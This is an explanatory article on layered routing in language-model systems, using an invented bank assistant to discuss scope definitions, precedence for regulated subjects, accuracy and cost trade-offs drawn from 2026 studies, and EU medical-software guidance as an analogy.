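# Routing AI requests to the most specific tool or domain before a general model

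## What a layered router does

In a system built on language models, a router decides which service or model receives a request. *Doing More with Less*, a June 2026 survey of routing methods by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, describes a pool of candidates from which the router picks the one to invoke next. A candidate can be a model, a specialised tool, a retrieval system or a whole workflow. According to the survey, most systems still send every query to one generalist model.

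A layered router ranks the destinations in its pool before it chooses one. Most are specialists, which are tools, services or models with a declared, limited scope, meaning the set of requests their builders intend them to handle. Destinations with the same rank form a layer, and a common arrangement has three layers. The router first tries a regulated layer, for subjects under legal, policy or safety rules, then a domain layer, with specialists for other subjects, and finally a general model, which takes requests that no specialist appears to cover. Within a layer, the router follows a most-specific-first rule and chooses the destination with the narrowest scope that covers the request.

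### A bank's assistant

An invented bank will serve as the example throughout. Customers type requests into its assistant, and behind the assistant stand seven destinations.

| Layer | Destination | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated | Investment advice | Requests for a recommendation on what this customer should buy, keep or sell |
| Regulated | Complaints | Grievances that the customer wants the bank to put right |
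| Regulated | Protected operations | Instructions that move money or change the security of an account |
| Domain | Fund facts | Published facts about the bank's funds, such as charges and past returns |
| Domain | Account analysis | Calculations on the customer's own balances, holdings and transactions |
| Domain | Card support | Fees, faults and use of the bank's cards |
| General | General model | Every request |

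Suppose a customer types "Send £400 to my landlord". The router reads the text and any context the system supplies, such as earlier messages and whether the customer has signed in. It compares the request with the scopes, starting with the regulated layer, and finds that the protected operations scope covers instructions to move money. This match identifies only the subject of the request, so a separate permission check determines whether this customer may make this payment in this session. If the payment is permitted, the system dispatches the request, which means passing it to the payment service to run. The customer gets a confirmation, and the system records the route.

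If the check fails, the payment service does not run, and what happens next depends on how the builder designed the system. One option is fallback, which means sending the request to another destination, usually the general model, when the preferred one does not match or the system withholds it. The general model is a poor substitute for a payment service because it can describe the transfer but cannot make it. It is more sensible for the system to stop or ask the customer to sign in.

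*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a similar chain in an imaginary fleet of autonomous vehicles. When an over-temperature alert arrives, a planner, often a generative model, drafts a hypothesis (recent fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells) and proposes tests. A verifier compares the proposal with policy and known failure modes, a tool router fills in the calls, and an execution gateway validates the parameters and runs a simulation in a sandbox. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervisor authorises a reversible command that lowers the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the system halts, gives a short explanation and hands over to a person. Nowaczyk splits the work this way so that faults stay where they arise. The planner may invent something, but the router can reject a malformed or forbidden call, and the sandbox contains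 the side effects. This argument rests on the system's design, and the fleet is an illustration rather than a test of it.

Two more of the bank's requests are easy to route. "What does the Northern fund charge each year?" matches nothing in the regulated layer and clearly belongs under fund facts. "Help me word a retirement card for a colleague" should go to the general model because it is outside every specialist's scope. A crude keyword rule would misroute it by matching the word "card" to the bank's cards.

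A fourth request is harder: "Has the Northern fund been worth it for me?" The customer may want the fund's past return after charges, which is a matter for fund facts, or what their own holding has earned, which calls for account analysis. They may also be wondering whether to sell, which is a matter for investment advice. Because the regulated layer comes first, the router has to determine whether the customer wants advice before it checks the other two readings, even though the wording doesn't make this clear.

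### What "most specific" means

Destination d is more specific than destination e if the scope of d lies wholly inside the scope of e and the two scopes are not equal, written S(d) ⊂ S(e). The most specific match for a request is a destination whose scope contains the request and lies inside the scope of every other destination whose scope contains the request.

One destination is more specific than another if its scope lies wholly inside the other's, regardless of how many requests each receives. Fund facts may get a tenth of the traffic of account analysis, but it is not more specific, because neither scope contains the other. If the bank adds a service for card use abroad, that service is more specific than card support, so it gets a question about a payment that failed in Lisbon, while other card questions still go to card support. The general model comes last under this rule because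 its scope includes every request.

Internet routing has used the same rule for decades, and there it can be applied exactly. An IP version 4 address is a string of 32 bits, and each entry in a router's table covers all the addresses that begin with a given string, called a prefix. *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers* (Baker, 1995) describes the procedure as a series of prunings. The router starts with the whole table, removes every entry whose prefix doesn't match the packet's destination, and then keeps only the entries with the longest prefix. For example, a packet addressed to 10.144.2.5 matches the entries 10.0.0.0/8, 10.144.0.0/16 and 10.144.2.0/24, where the number after the slash is the length of the prefix in bits. These entries cover about 16.8 million, 65,536 and 256 addresses respectively, and the router keeps the /24 because it has the longest prefix.

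The procedure cannot end in a tie between two different prefixes, because prefixes never partly overlap. If a longer prefix begins with all the bits of a shorter one, its block of addresses lies inside the shorter prefix's block. If the two differ in any of those bits, no address can match both. The prefixes that match a given address are therefore nested, with a single innermost one. (Several routes may lead to that same prefix, and Baker has further rules for choosing among them.) A default route has a prefix of length zero, so it matches every address and handles those with no explicit entry.

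When an organisation changes its internet provider but keeps its old addresses, the new provider announces the organisation's own, longer prefix, and traffic follows that prefix rather than the old provider's larger block (Fuller and Li, 2006, *CIDR Address Strategy*). Nobody has to edit the larger block. Similarly, the bank's service for cards abroad can handle an exception to a wider scope without anyone having to rewrite that scope.

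The default route also has a limit that a builder of assistants could easily miss. A network that announces a block of addresses to its neighbours must discard packets for any part of the block that it cannot reach. Fuller and Li rule out passing them to a less specific route, including the default, because the packets could then loop. The bank has a different reason not to fall back on the general model when its investment-advice service is down. A request for advice is still on topic, and the outage does not make the general model fit to answer it.

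Unlike prefixes, subjects in ordinary language can overlap without one containing the other. "My card failed in a restaurant and I want compensation" falls under both card support and complaints. The router sends it to complaints because the bank gave that layer priority, not because complaints is more specific. Layer order cannot settle overlaps within the domain layer. Once the router has ruled out advice, the question of whether the Northern fund was "worth it" could still go to either fund facts or account analysis, and neither is the more specific match.

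A layered router has to estimate whether a request belongs to a scope, using keywords, similarity to stored examples or a trained classifier, whereas an internet router can compare address bits. A request can therefore end up at the general model either because it lies outside every specialist's scope or because the router could not tell. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe one system, Composition-of-Experts, that deliberately treats both cases the same way. It assigns each query to a domain, then relabels the query "general" if the uncertainty of that assignment exceeds a threshold. For MoDEM, another router that sorts by domain, they report accuracy of 77 to 97% in the specialised areas and as low as 53% on queries labelled "other", a weakness that a default route on the internet does not share.

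### The origin in language-model systems

The pattern goes back at least to May 2022, when Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, described an architecture built at the company AI21 Labs. The letters stand for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, and the authors pronounce them "miracle". A MRKL system has an extendable set of modules, which they call experts, and a router that sends each input to the module that "can best respond". Some modules are neural, among them the general-purpose model and smaller specialised ones. Others are symbolic, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a call to a database. (These experts are separate components. The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model are sub-networks inside one model, which its makers train together with the gate that selects them.)

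Karpas and colleagues claimed six benefits over a single model fine-tuned on many tasks. The first they listed is "safe fallback", meaning that when no expert matches, "the router sends the input directly to the general-purpose huge LM". They also expected that builders could easily add experts without harming the existing ones, and that users would get a reason for an answer ("1+1=2 because the calculator said so"). The other three were up-to-date information, access to proprietary data, and splitting a compound question among several experts.

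"Safe" in that list means only that an unmatched input still has somewhere to go. The same paper describes the output of even huge models as "in many cases wrong", so the fallback sends the input to the component whose errors the experts were meant to avoid. This hardly matters for the retirement card, but it matters a good deal for a request for advice that the router failed to recognise. The claim about adding experts also needs a qualification, which the paper only partly supplies. The old experts stay as they were, but the router needs retraining and may then send some of their requests elsewhere. MRKL also has no regulated layer or rule of precedence, so the router decides what counts as "best".

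Karpas and colleagues leave how the router should choose to a separate discussion. Their experiments test the next step, extracting the numbers and the operation from the text once the router has picked the calculator. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on one-digit additions always passed the right arguments for additions of up to nine digits. GPT-3, working without a calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. But after training on numerals, the model handled numbers written as words in only 16% of cases, though training on words carried over to numerals almost perfectly. In the bank example, a router can correctly choose protected operations for "send four hundred pounds" and still pass the wrong sum to the payment service.

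Access to data is a better reason to build a router today than GPT-3's poor arithmetic, because training can't give a general model the contents of a customer's account right now. Nowaczyk adds control to the case for MRKL, since each module has explicit inputs, outputs and error codes, and each tool can have narrow authority. However, developers must integrate the tools and keep track of their versions.

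### Subject, difficulty and price

Much of the research on routing has a different aim, which is to save money. In the formulation that Varangot-Reille and colleagues use, the router R picks, for a query q, the model M with the highest expected quality s, among those whose cost C stays within a budget B:

R(q) = arg max s(q, M), subject to C(q, M) ≤ B.

One kind of router scores each model by the quality of its answer minus its cost, weighted by how much the operator cares about cost. It tries to predict how difficult a query is and sends easy ones to a small, cheap model. Some systems, called cascades, let the small model answer first and call a larger one only if the answer looks inadequate. Cascades are poorly suited to a bank's regulated subjects, because the small model will have written investment advice before anyone evaluates it.

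Routing by subject and routing by difficulty have different strengths. In one comparison reported by the survey, a router that judged individual queries reached 64.3% accuracy on data related to its training set, against 52.2% for routing by domain. On unfamiliar data it did worse, and routing by domain held up better. For a regulated subject, though, routers should be compared by the consequences of their errors rather than by accuracy. If a difficulty router errs, the bank overpays or the customer gets a weaker answer, but if a subject router sends a request for advice to fund facts, the request bypasses the rules on advice, even if the answer is good.

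Many products mix the two. Varangot-Reille and colleagues describe routing before generation as judging a query's complexity "and/or topic". Composition-of-Experts does both, first sorting queries by domain and then assigning the domains to models to keep costs within a budget. Varangot-Reille and colleagues have the impression that most companies want to direct queries to specific tools, prompts or scripts, and do so using simple methods such as conditional rules, similarity to examples or a prompt that asks a model to classify the query. They base this on publicly available toolkits, which are better evidence of what developers can use than of what any particular company runs.

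A layered router can combine the two if it considers the subject first. Scope, layer order and permission narrow the pool to the destinations that may take the request, and the formula above then applies to those destinations. At the bank, a greeting and a request to explain the history of mortgages both belong in the general layer. If that layer holds a small model and a large one, the small one can take the greeting.

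## Deciding whether separate layers are worth having

To divide its assistant into layers, the bank has to write down scopes, build a router and maintain seven destinations instead of one. This extra work is only worth doing if the layers do better than a single general model with access to the same tools and data.

The case for separate layers is that specialists may be more accurate and may cost less to run, each can have narrower permissions, and a team can update one without changing the others. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of how the sub-networks inside large models specialise, claims similar benefits in an appendix about applications, including fewer domain errors, cheaper operation and easier compliance, but does not measure them there.

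Researchers and vendors who measured cost and accuracy in 2026 often found large savings, but the accuracy results were mixed, and several were unfavorable to specialists. Narrower permissions and independent updating are mostly matters of design, so the arguments for them, such as Nowaczyk's, don't depend on test scores in the same way.

### The break-even condition

Suppose specialists answer a share s of requests correctly when the router picks the right one, and a share w when it picks the wrong one. The general model answers a share g of the same requests correctly. If the router picks correctly for a share p of requests, the accuracy of the whole system is

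ps + (1 − p)w.

Routing pays on accuracy only if this exceeds g. Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by s − w, which is positive as long as the right specialist does better than the wrong one, gives

p > (g − w)/(s − w).

If s = 0.92, w = 0.40 and g = 0.85 (illustrative numbers, not measurements), the router must be right more than 0.45/0.52 of the time, or about 87%. If a new general model raises g to 0.90, the threshold rises to 0.50/0.52, or about 96%, so the tolerable rate of misrouting falls from about 13% to about 4%. Once g reaches s, even a perfect router brings no gain. MoDEM's routing accuracy of 77 to 97% in its specialised areas ranges from below the first threshold to above the second.

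The formula treats every routing error as a trip to the wrong specialist. In a layered router, some errors send a request to the general model instead, and there the customer gets the same answer as without routing. Let c be the share of requests that reach the right specialist and e the share that reach a wrong one, with the rest going to the general model. Routing then pays if

c(s − g) > e(g − w).

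If the general model's accuracy, g, is 0.85, each question routed correctly gains 7 points of accuracy and each one sent to a wrong specialist loses 45. The router therefore needs more than six correct routes for every wrong one to beat the general model alone. If g is 0.90, it needs more than 25. Suppose that, out of 100 card questions, the bank's router sends 80 to card support, 12 to the general model and 8 to a wrong specialist. With g at 0.85, the system answers 87 correctly on average, compared with 85 for the general model alone. With g at 0.90, it answers 87.6 correctly, compared with 90 for the general model alone.

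When the router is unsure about an ordinary subject, sending the request to the general model is as accurate as having no router. This does not carry over to regulated subjects, where the bank may not want the general model to answer at all. It also helps if a specialist can recognise a request that is not its own and hand it back. If that raises w from 0.40 to 0.70, the original threshold of 87% falls to 68%.

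To measure g fairly, the bank should give the general model a read-only balance lookup. A general model that cannot see customer accounts will get nearly every question about a balance wrong, which makes any account specialist look excellent.

### Specialists against current general models

The calculation assumes that s is greater than g, but several comparisons from 2026 suggest that a builder can't count on this. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 systems on 405 investigations of natural disasters, in which an agent has to find the relevant files, do the calculations and explain what happened. The main score, Core, runs from 0 to 100 and averages the correctness of the answer and the quality of the research behind it. Two models specialised in earth science, GeoGPT and GeohazardGPT, scored 24.74 and 31.10, while two general models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, scored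 78.06 and 84.97.

Much of that gap probably has little to do with specialisation. Qwen3-235B, a general model with openly available weights, scored only 33.31 on the same test, which suggests that the specialised models score low mainly because open models lag behind the frontier, rather than because of their specialised training. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experiments from images and text, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%, but the two groups contain quite different models, so this gap is also hard to attribute to specialisation. The best specialised model scored 29.0%, higher than several mid-tier general models.

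*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it holds the model family fixed. It tested a general-purpose version of Llama-3.1-8B against versions fine-tuned for medicine, meaning trained further on a narrower set of examples. The medical version did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. Analysis of the model's components suggests that fine-tuning put too much weight on the parts that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's knowledge. The model is small by current standards, and the result covers only medicine.

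General models are also trained on much more text than they used to be. When researchers built ConfliBERT, a model for texts about political conflict, the best general alternative had been trained on about 3.3 billion tokens (word fragments). *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) points out that 2 trillion tokens of training data include a great deal of conflict reporting. The paper concludes that training a specialist model from scratch on domain text is worth less and less, and recommends fine-tuning the latest general model on the task instead.

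Other results, mostly from vendors, favour specialised models. *Who Decides Which Model Runs?* (Patience, 2026) reviews what four companies achieved by customising Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small open model from the chip maker NVIDIA. The security company CrowdStrike raised its recall of harmless cases by 45 points and approached the performance of a larger customised model at about a fifth of the cost. Harvey, which makes legal software, gained 8.3 points on completing legal tasks. Patience notes that NVIDIA picked these partners and that all of them have strong machine-learning teams. Most of the gains are also relative to the uncustomised model, so they show that s can rise but not that it exceeds the g of a frontier model.

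No single general model is best at everything. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), different models led in web design, repository-level coding and long professional tasks in August 2026. On the paper's tests, a router that chose between only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could do as well as picking the best model for each task with hindsight.

A specialist in a layered router therefore doesn't need to be a specially trained model. At the bank, account analysis could run on the same general model that handles everything else, with different instructions and access to the customer's transactions. The tests of domain-trained models are evidence against building specialists through domain training, but they are much weaker evidence about giving a strong general model a narrow job and the right tools.

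### The EarthVerse routing study

Cui and colleagues also tested how many tools, and which ones, to give an agent. They kept the model (GPT-5.5), its reasoning setting and the tasks the same and varied the selection from a catalogue of 170 tools. Six are general tools for finding files, reading them, searching text, inspecting tables, running Python code and submitting the answer. The rest are for particular subjects, such as meteorology or fire.

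| Tools available to the agent | Core score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Six general tools | 64.98 | 230,000 |
| Full catalogue of 170 | 55.18 | 273,000 |
| Top 10 chosen by a router | 65.19 | 216,000 |
| Top 20 chosen by a router | 66.39 | 180,000 |
| Tools for one domain workflow, chosen by a router | 56.40 | 220,000 |
| Specialist tools only | 60.08 | 295,000 |
| General and specialist tools | 61.04 | 195,000 |

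The agent did worst when it was shown every tool. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the extra tools offering similar ways to do an analysis, each with its own assumptions about units, variables and averaging, and to the agent mixing their outputs as if they were comparable. The number of tools alone does not explain the loss, because the score did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew. It was higher with 100 tools (63.54) than with 10.

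The routers read the task and a description of its files before the agent began work. The top-20 router scored each tool for relevance and gave the agent the best 20, which beat providing the full catalogue by 11.21 points and used 34% fewer tokens. The workflow router chose a subject area first and supplied that area's tools, but it recovered hardly any of the loss. Cui and colleagues call this approach brittle because it can commit to a domain before the evidence justifies the choice. An investigation that seems to be about a flood may turn out to depend on a landslide, and by then the agent has the wrong tools.

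The agent with only specialist tools looked at the fewest files, even though its calls succeeded 97.59% of the time, the highest rate in the study. It had no general tools for listing files, searching them or running calculations, which plausibly made it harder to connect a specialist tool's output to the question. The scores support this explanation only weakly, since restoring the general tools raised the result by less than a point.

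Cui and colleagues recommend treating a route as a "revisable prior". The system keeps a small general core available, adds specialist methods when the data they need become available, and drops the first route if the evidence favors another. For the bank's question about whether the Northern fund had been "worth it", this would mean keeping account lookups available even after the router has chosen fund facts.

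The study used a small subset of the benchmark, and its per-task averages move in steps of 0.05, which suggests about 20 tasks. Cui and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the comparison of routers. In a related experiment on the same tasks, hiding the meaning of tool names lowered the score by 8.28 points, but the confidence interval for even this larger difference ran from a loss of 23.57 to a gain of 6.33. The top-20 router's lead of 1.41 points over six general tools is therefore no evidence that routing beats a small, well-chosen general set. Its lead over the full catalogue is more believable, but the result needs to be repeated with other models and tasks.

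Choosing tools better may also bring little further gain. When Cui and colleagues told the agent which classes of tool were useful, the score rose only 2.19 points over the top-20 router, with an interval that included zero. Telling it which files were relevant added 14.72 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

### A plain model or a full agent

The bank's general layer raises the related question of which requests need one quick answer and which need an agent that plans, searches and calls tools over many steps. In *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a router to make this choice. They first ran both the quick system and the agent on sample questions and stored the answers and the time each took, without recording which answers were correct. For a new question, a language model looks up similar past cases and follows a fixed rubric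 to decide which system should answer.

The test questions came from MMLU, which has academic multiple-choice questions, and GAIA, which has open-ended tasks that often require research. On questions outside the stored set, the plain model was right 64% of the time and took about 5 seconds, while the agent was right 87% of the time and took 232 seconds. Routing between them gave 77% accuracy in 92 seconds. The router saved a lot of time compared with running the agent on everything, but it was less accurate.

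Wang and colleagues also tried a router that had only written descriptions of what each system could do. With GPT-5 making the decisions, it scored 0.41 on their scale from 0 to 1, against 0.75 for the full method. Part of that gap arose because one of the three test sets consisted of the same 87 questions that were in the full method's memory, and another consisted of paraphrases of them. On the new questions the scores were 0.26 and 0.61, so past cases still helped a great deal, although they call routing a "relatively hard problem". The systems that answered the questions were GPT-4o and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind current models. A stronger plain model would handle more of the questions alone, so the router would have to learn a different boundary between the two systems.

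### What routing saves

The evidence on cost is more favourable. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cut costs by 40 to 85% on six tasks from finance, customer service and law, while keeping 96 to 100% of the quality on structured tasks. But for generated text, human judges found that only 74.5% of the routed outputs matched or beat a frontier model's. *Switchcraft*, a May 2026 paper from Microsoft, reports that its router for tool calls was right 82.9% of the time, which was at least as good as the best single model, and cost 84% less.

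The best-known claim of the year comes from NVIDIA, which in August 2026 released NeMo Switchyard, an open-source library that chooses a model for each step of an agent's work. NVIDIA said the library kept "frontier-level accuracy" at nearly one-third of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The figure comes from internal benchmarks, which Business Standard points out are not an independent audit. Patience reads the company's chart as showing that the cost fell from about $180 to $95 when Lightning joined Opus, and then to about $72 with two more open models, which is 40% of the original cost rather than a third. Most of the saving came from adding one cheap model, and the baseline used Opus for every step, which Patience says no cost-sensitive team does.

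NVIDIA's partner LangChain published a more detailed test in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026). It covered 145 tasks, including customer support and incident investigation. Each task started on Lightning, and a third model judged every step. After two bad verdicts in a row, the task moved to Opus and stayed there.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost per run |
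|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Routed | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Lightning alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

Routing cost 74% less than using the expensive model but was six points less accurate. It scored 2.3 points higher than the cheap model, but individual runs varied by 2.7 points, so Tangedipalli and Singh do not claim that routing improved on the cheap model's accuracy. The judge accounted for 21.2% of the routed spending. They calculate that routing can cost less than the expensive model only if the share of steps sent to the cheap model exceeds the judge's cost divided by the price gap between the two models. Here that threshold was $0.64 divided by $10.73, or about 6%, and the actual share was 93%. If two models are close in price, the threshold can exceed 100%, in which case routing cannot save money.

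This condition leaves out the cost of a failed task. Opus alone completed about nine more tasks per run than the routed system and cost $8.45 more, so each extra success cost about a dollar. If a failure at the bank leads to a phone call that costs more than a dollar to answer, using Opus for everything is cheaper overall. A single mid-priced model may do even better. In EarthVerse, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 98% of the Core score of GPT-5.6 Sol at 44% of the cost, without a router.

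### Permissions and updating

Narrower permissions are a good reason to separate the service that moves money from everything else, but they do not by themselves require a layered router. The bank's permission check in front of the payment service works just as well when a single general model chooses the tools. Investment advice, by contrast, is a stronger argument for a regulated layer than any average accuracy score, because the harm lies in the text itself. The bank has no later tool call to block, so the system has to recognise the request before a model answers it.

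Separate layers can be updated independently only to a degree. In a technical post on Switchyard, NVIDIA explains that the routing code refers to each model by a name, so a team can replace the model behind that name without changing the code. But Business Standard notes that a routing policy can stop working well when models or prices change. In the illustration above, upgrading only the general model raised the threshold the router had to meet from 87% to 96%, even though the specialists stayed the same. After an upgrade like that, the bank would have to measure again whether each domain specialist is still worth having.

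Card support is the least likely to justify a separate layer. It has no special rules, and a general model that can search the bank's published card terms may answer most card questions. The bank could reasonably start without the layer and add it only if tests on real card questions show that the gain outweighs the router's mistakes.

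## Drawing up the layers and the order in which they are tried

If the bank keeps all seven destinations, it needs a catalogue with an entry for each one before anyone writes routing code. A team draws it up by listing the services, recording which requests each one handles and which it leaves to others, and marking those under special rules. The team then looks for overlaps, decides which service should handle the requests in each, and names an owner for every entry. The one-line scopes given earlier explain the idea, but they leave too many requests undecided to build from.

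### Writing the entries

The team should base the list on what the system can actually do. A diagram's single "protected operations" box covers payments, new payees, password changes and card freezes, which need separate entries if the bank applies different rules to them. The team should also look for unlisted services, such as an old tool for ordering replacement cards, because the general model may still be able to call them.

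A scope should describe what the customer wants done, rather than the words they are likely to use. It should also have exclusions, which name similar requests that belong elsewhere. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant in a clinical research platform. It is meant only to answer questions about configuration and documentation, but a user may still ask it to make a diagnosis or choose a treatment. Even a medically correct answer could breach regulatory boundaries. Zhou recommends refusing or redirecting such requests and testing for them explicitly. The bank can therefore turn each exclusion into a set of test requests.

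Here are two of the bank's entries, written out in full.

| Field | Investment advice | Fund facts |
|---|---|---|
| Includes | Recommendations on what this customer should buy, keep or sell; opinions on whether a holding is worth having | Charges, past returns and risk ratings that the bank has published |
| Excludes | Definitions of financial terms (general model); published figures, if the customer wants no opinion (fund facts) | Opinions on buying, keeping or selling (investment advice); the customer's own gains and losses (account analysis) |
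| Special rules | The bank's rules on advice | None |
| Overlaps with | Fund facts, account analysis, protected operations | Investment advice, account analysis |
| Precedence | Before every domain service | After investment advice; after account analysis if the answer needs the customer's own data |
| Owner | Head of advice compliance | Fund information manager |

Each exclusion has a destination next to it, and the team should check that the destination's own entry covers the request. For example, "Which fund suits someone who retires in ten years?" asks for an opinion, so fund facts excludes it. But it doesn't mention this customer, so on a strict reading investment advice doesn't include it either. The question would then go to the general model, which would answer it without applying the rules on advice. The bank has to decide whether investment advice covers recommendations for an unnamed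 person. It probably should, since most people who type that question are asking about themselves.

To find overlaps, the team can go through the specialists in pairs and try to write a request that both would accept. Six specialists make 15 pairs. In nine of these, one service is regulated and the other is not, so the order of the layers decides which one gets the request. Each of the other six pairs needs its own rule, unless one scope lies inside the other. For fund facts and account analysis, the bank could send any request that needs the customer's own data to account analysis. The number of pairs grows quickly (20 specialists make 190), which is another reason not to add a specialist without a measured gain.

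The owner of an entry approves changes to its scope, rules on disputed requests, and repeats the tests when someone changes the model or tools behind the service. Where a regulated scope borders a domain scope, the regulated service's owner should make the final decision. Suppose the fund facts team adds a feature that sorts funds by how well they match a customer's age and income. The fund facts service now produces something very close to a recommendation, even though nobody has edited the advice entry. The head of advice compliance can catch this before release only if they must approve changes to neighbouring scopes.

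### Why the regulated layer comes first

A customer who asks "Is the Northern fund's 0.4% charge low enough for me to buy it?" wants to know whether to buy the fund. But most of the wording is about a published charge, so a matching method might score fund facts at 0.93 and investment advice at 0.61 (invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1). If the router takes the closest match, it will send the question to fund facts instead of the advice service.

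Adding a bonus to the scores of regulated services is a poor fix. A bonus of 0.2 raises investment advice to 0.81, which is still not the highest score. A bigger bonus would put it first here, but the bank would then be weighing a legal duty against a similarity score, and on some other request an unregulated service would still score higher.

Layer order avoids the trade, because it narrows the pool before the router compares quality and price. If P(q) is the set of destinations that may take the request, the cost formula from the first section becomes

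R(q) = arg max s(q, M) over M in P(q), subject to C(q, M) ≤ B.

For the question about the charge, P(q) contains only investment advice, so the router ignores the 0.93 for fund facts and decides only whether 0.61 is high enough to match advice. The most-specific-first rule also applies only within P(q), so a domain service outside P(q) can't receive a regulated request just because it is very narrow. If nothing in P(q) fits the budget B, the bank has to spend more or leave the request unanswered, because it can't use a cheaper destination outside P(q).

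However, a broadly written regulated scope also draws in harmless requests. Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 requests a day and 200 of them seek advice. With a fairly tight scope, the router might catch 95% of those and wrongly pull in 4% of the rest, which gives 190 requests for advice and 392 harmless ones. If the bank widens the scope to catch 99%, and the share of harmless requests it pulls in rises to 10%, the router catches 198 requests for advice and 980 harmless ones. The bank catches eight more requests for advice, but 588 more customers who wanted a fact get questions about their income, a delay or a refusal. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a missed request for advice can do.

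Better exclusions reduce this problem, as does letting the advice service pass a request down to the domain layer once it determines that the customer wants only a figure. Passing requests down is safer than relying on fund facts to pass them up, because the staff who build the advice service know the rules on advice and can design it to recognise where they apply.

### How EU guidance divides medical software

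Makers of medical software have to draw a similar line. One hospital product may store patient records, handle invoices and calculate radiotherapy doses, and EU law on medical devices covers only some of those modules. The standard reference is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which revises the 2019 edition. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and its guidance is not legally binding.

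Whether a module is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. A module that calculates a drug dose for a particular patient is a medical device, and one that sends invoices is not. A module doesn't qualify just because a malfunction could hurt someone, which keeps the regulated part fairly narrow. A bank that followed the same approach would define its advice scope by what the customer is asking for, rather than include every question about money that could end badly. It would also have to check its own advertising, because a help page that invites customers to ask the assistant which fund is right for them contradicts the exclusion in the fund facts entry.

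The guidance's requirements at the boundary between modules have become more detailed. In the 2019 edition, the Medical Device Coordination Group made the manufacturer responsible for identifying the modules' boundaries and interfaces. Only modules covered by the device rules must meet them and carry the CE mark, which signals conformity with EU requirements. But if a regulated module works with others, the whole combination, including the connections, must be safe and must not impair the regulated module.

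The 2025 revision keeps these duties and adds to them. Manufacturers must define the purpose of each module, document how the modules depend on each other, and tell users the scope and regulatory status of each one. They must also assess any non-medical functions that the medical module needs in order to work. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives the example of a medical extension that runs through the user interface of an unregulated platform. The platform stays unregulated, but the extension's manufacturer must include that interface when it evaluates the extension's usability and clinical performance.

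Specialists disagree about how much this changes. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, sees useful clarifications and no substantive changes. Sideri (2025), in *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU*, expects broader technical and clinical evaluations and more work for manufacturers. Both can be right, because the 2019 edition already required a safe combination and the revision specifies what a manufacturer has to examine to show it. Sideri also points out that the revision does not explain how to comply in practice when a product has many modules under overlapping laws, and that it has very few examples of AI software. A manufacturer that puts a chat assistant in front of several modules therefore has to work out much of how to comply by itself.

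In the bank's assistant, the chat window and the router correspond to the unregulated platform. Suppose a customer types "Should I sell the Northern fund, given that I need the money in March?" and the router passes on only "Should I sell the Northern fund?" The advice service may then follow every rule and still give bad advice. The bank should therefore test the advice service together with the router, from the typed message to the final reply.

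Under the guidance, in vitro diagnostic software, which interprets tests on samples from the body, takes the highest risk class given by any classification rule that fits it. This resembles checking the regulated layer first, although it classifies a whole product before sale rather than individual requests. Manufacturers must also reconsider a product's status whenever they change the product, because a new function can turn ordinary software into a medical device. In an example from the 2025 revision, simple retrieval of records falls outside the device rules, but a search that uses natural language processing and contributes to a medical purpose no longer counts as simple. A bank that replaces a plain lookup with a language model should likewise check whether its catalogue entry still describes the service.

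### Using a layer to limit the agent's tools

A scope can also limit what an agent can do once it has a request. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes a system limited in this way, which answers questions about Swiss companies from a database of over five million linked records. The researchers built the database from seven years of official notices.

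For each question, a language model picks one of five intents: identifying a company or person, exploring their connections, retrieving their history, computing statistics over the whole registry, or unrestricted exploration in several steps. The system then gives the agent only the tools for that intent. If a user asks for the top companies by capital, the agent gets functions that calculate totals and rankings but none for browsing, so it can't try to compute a total by paging through hundreds of company records. The agent has up to four rounds of tool calls, with feedback after a failed one. A separate call to the model then writes the answer.

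Capozzi and Helbing tested the system with and without the router. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Test | Measure | With router | Without router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 generated questions | Unsuccessful outcomes | 7.3% | 28.0% |
| 300 generated questions | Answer relevance | 0.689 | 0.742 |
| 300 generated questions | Completeness of the answer | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| 60 hand-written questions | Correctness | 0.828 | 0.708 |
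| 10 conversations | Share of successful turns | 0.742 | 0.542 |

On the generated questions, the answers were about equally good with or without the router, since neither difference in quality was statistically significant. The router had a large effect on failures. Of the 84 unsuccessful outcomes without it, 83 came from questions that involved working out which records belonged to the same name. Capozzi and Helbing conclude that the router's main contribution is reliability.

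The fourfold difference in failures is less reliable than it looks because the researchers detected failures differently in the two versions. For the full system, they used a rule to search the logs and answers for signs of trouble, such as errors and empty results. For the version without a router, they counted a single failed tool call as a failure, even if the agent recovered and answered well. This may partly explain why failures quadrupled while answer quality barely changed. The correctness scores on the 60 hand-written questions are better evidence because the same judge applied the same standard to both versions, although the researchers wrote the questions themselves.

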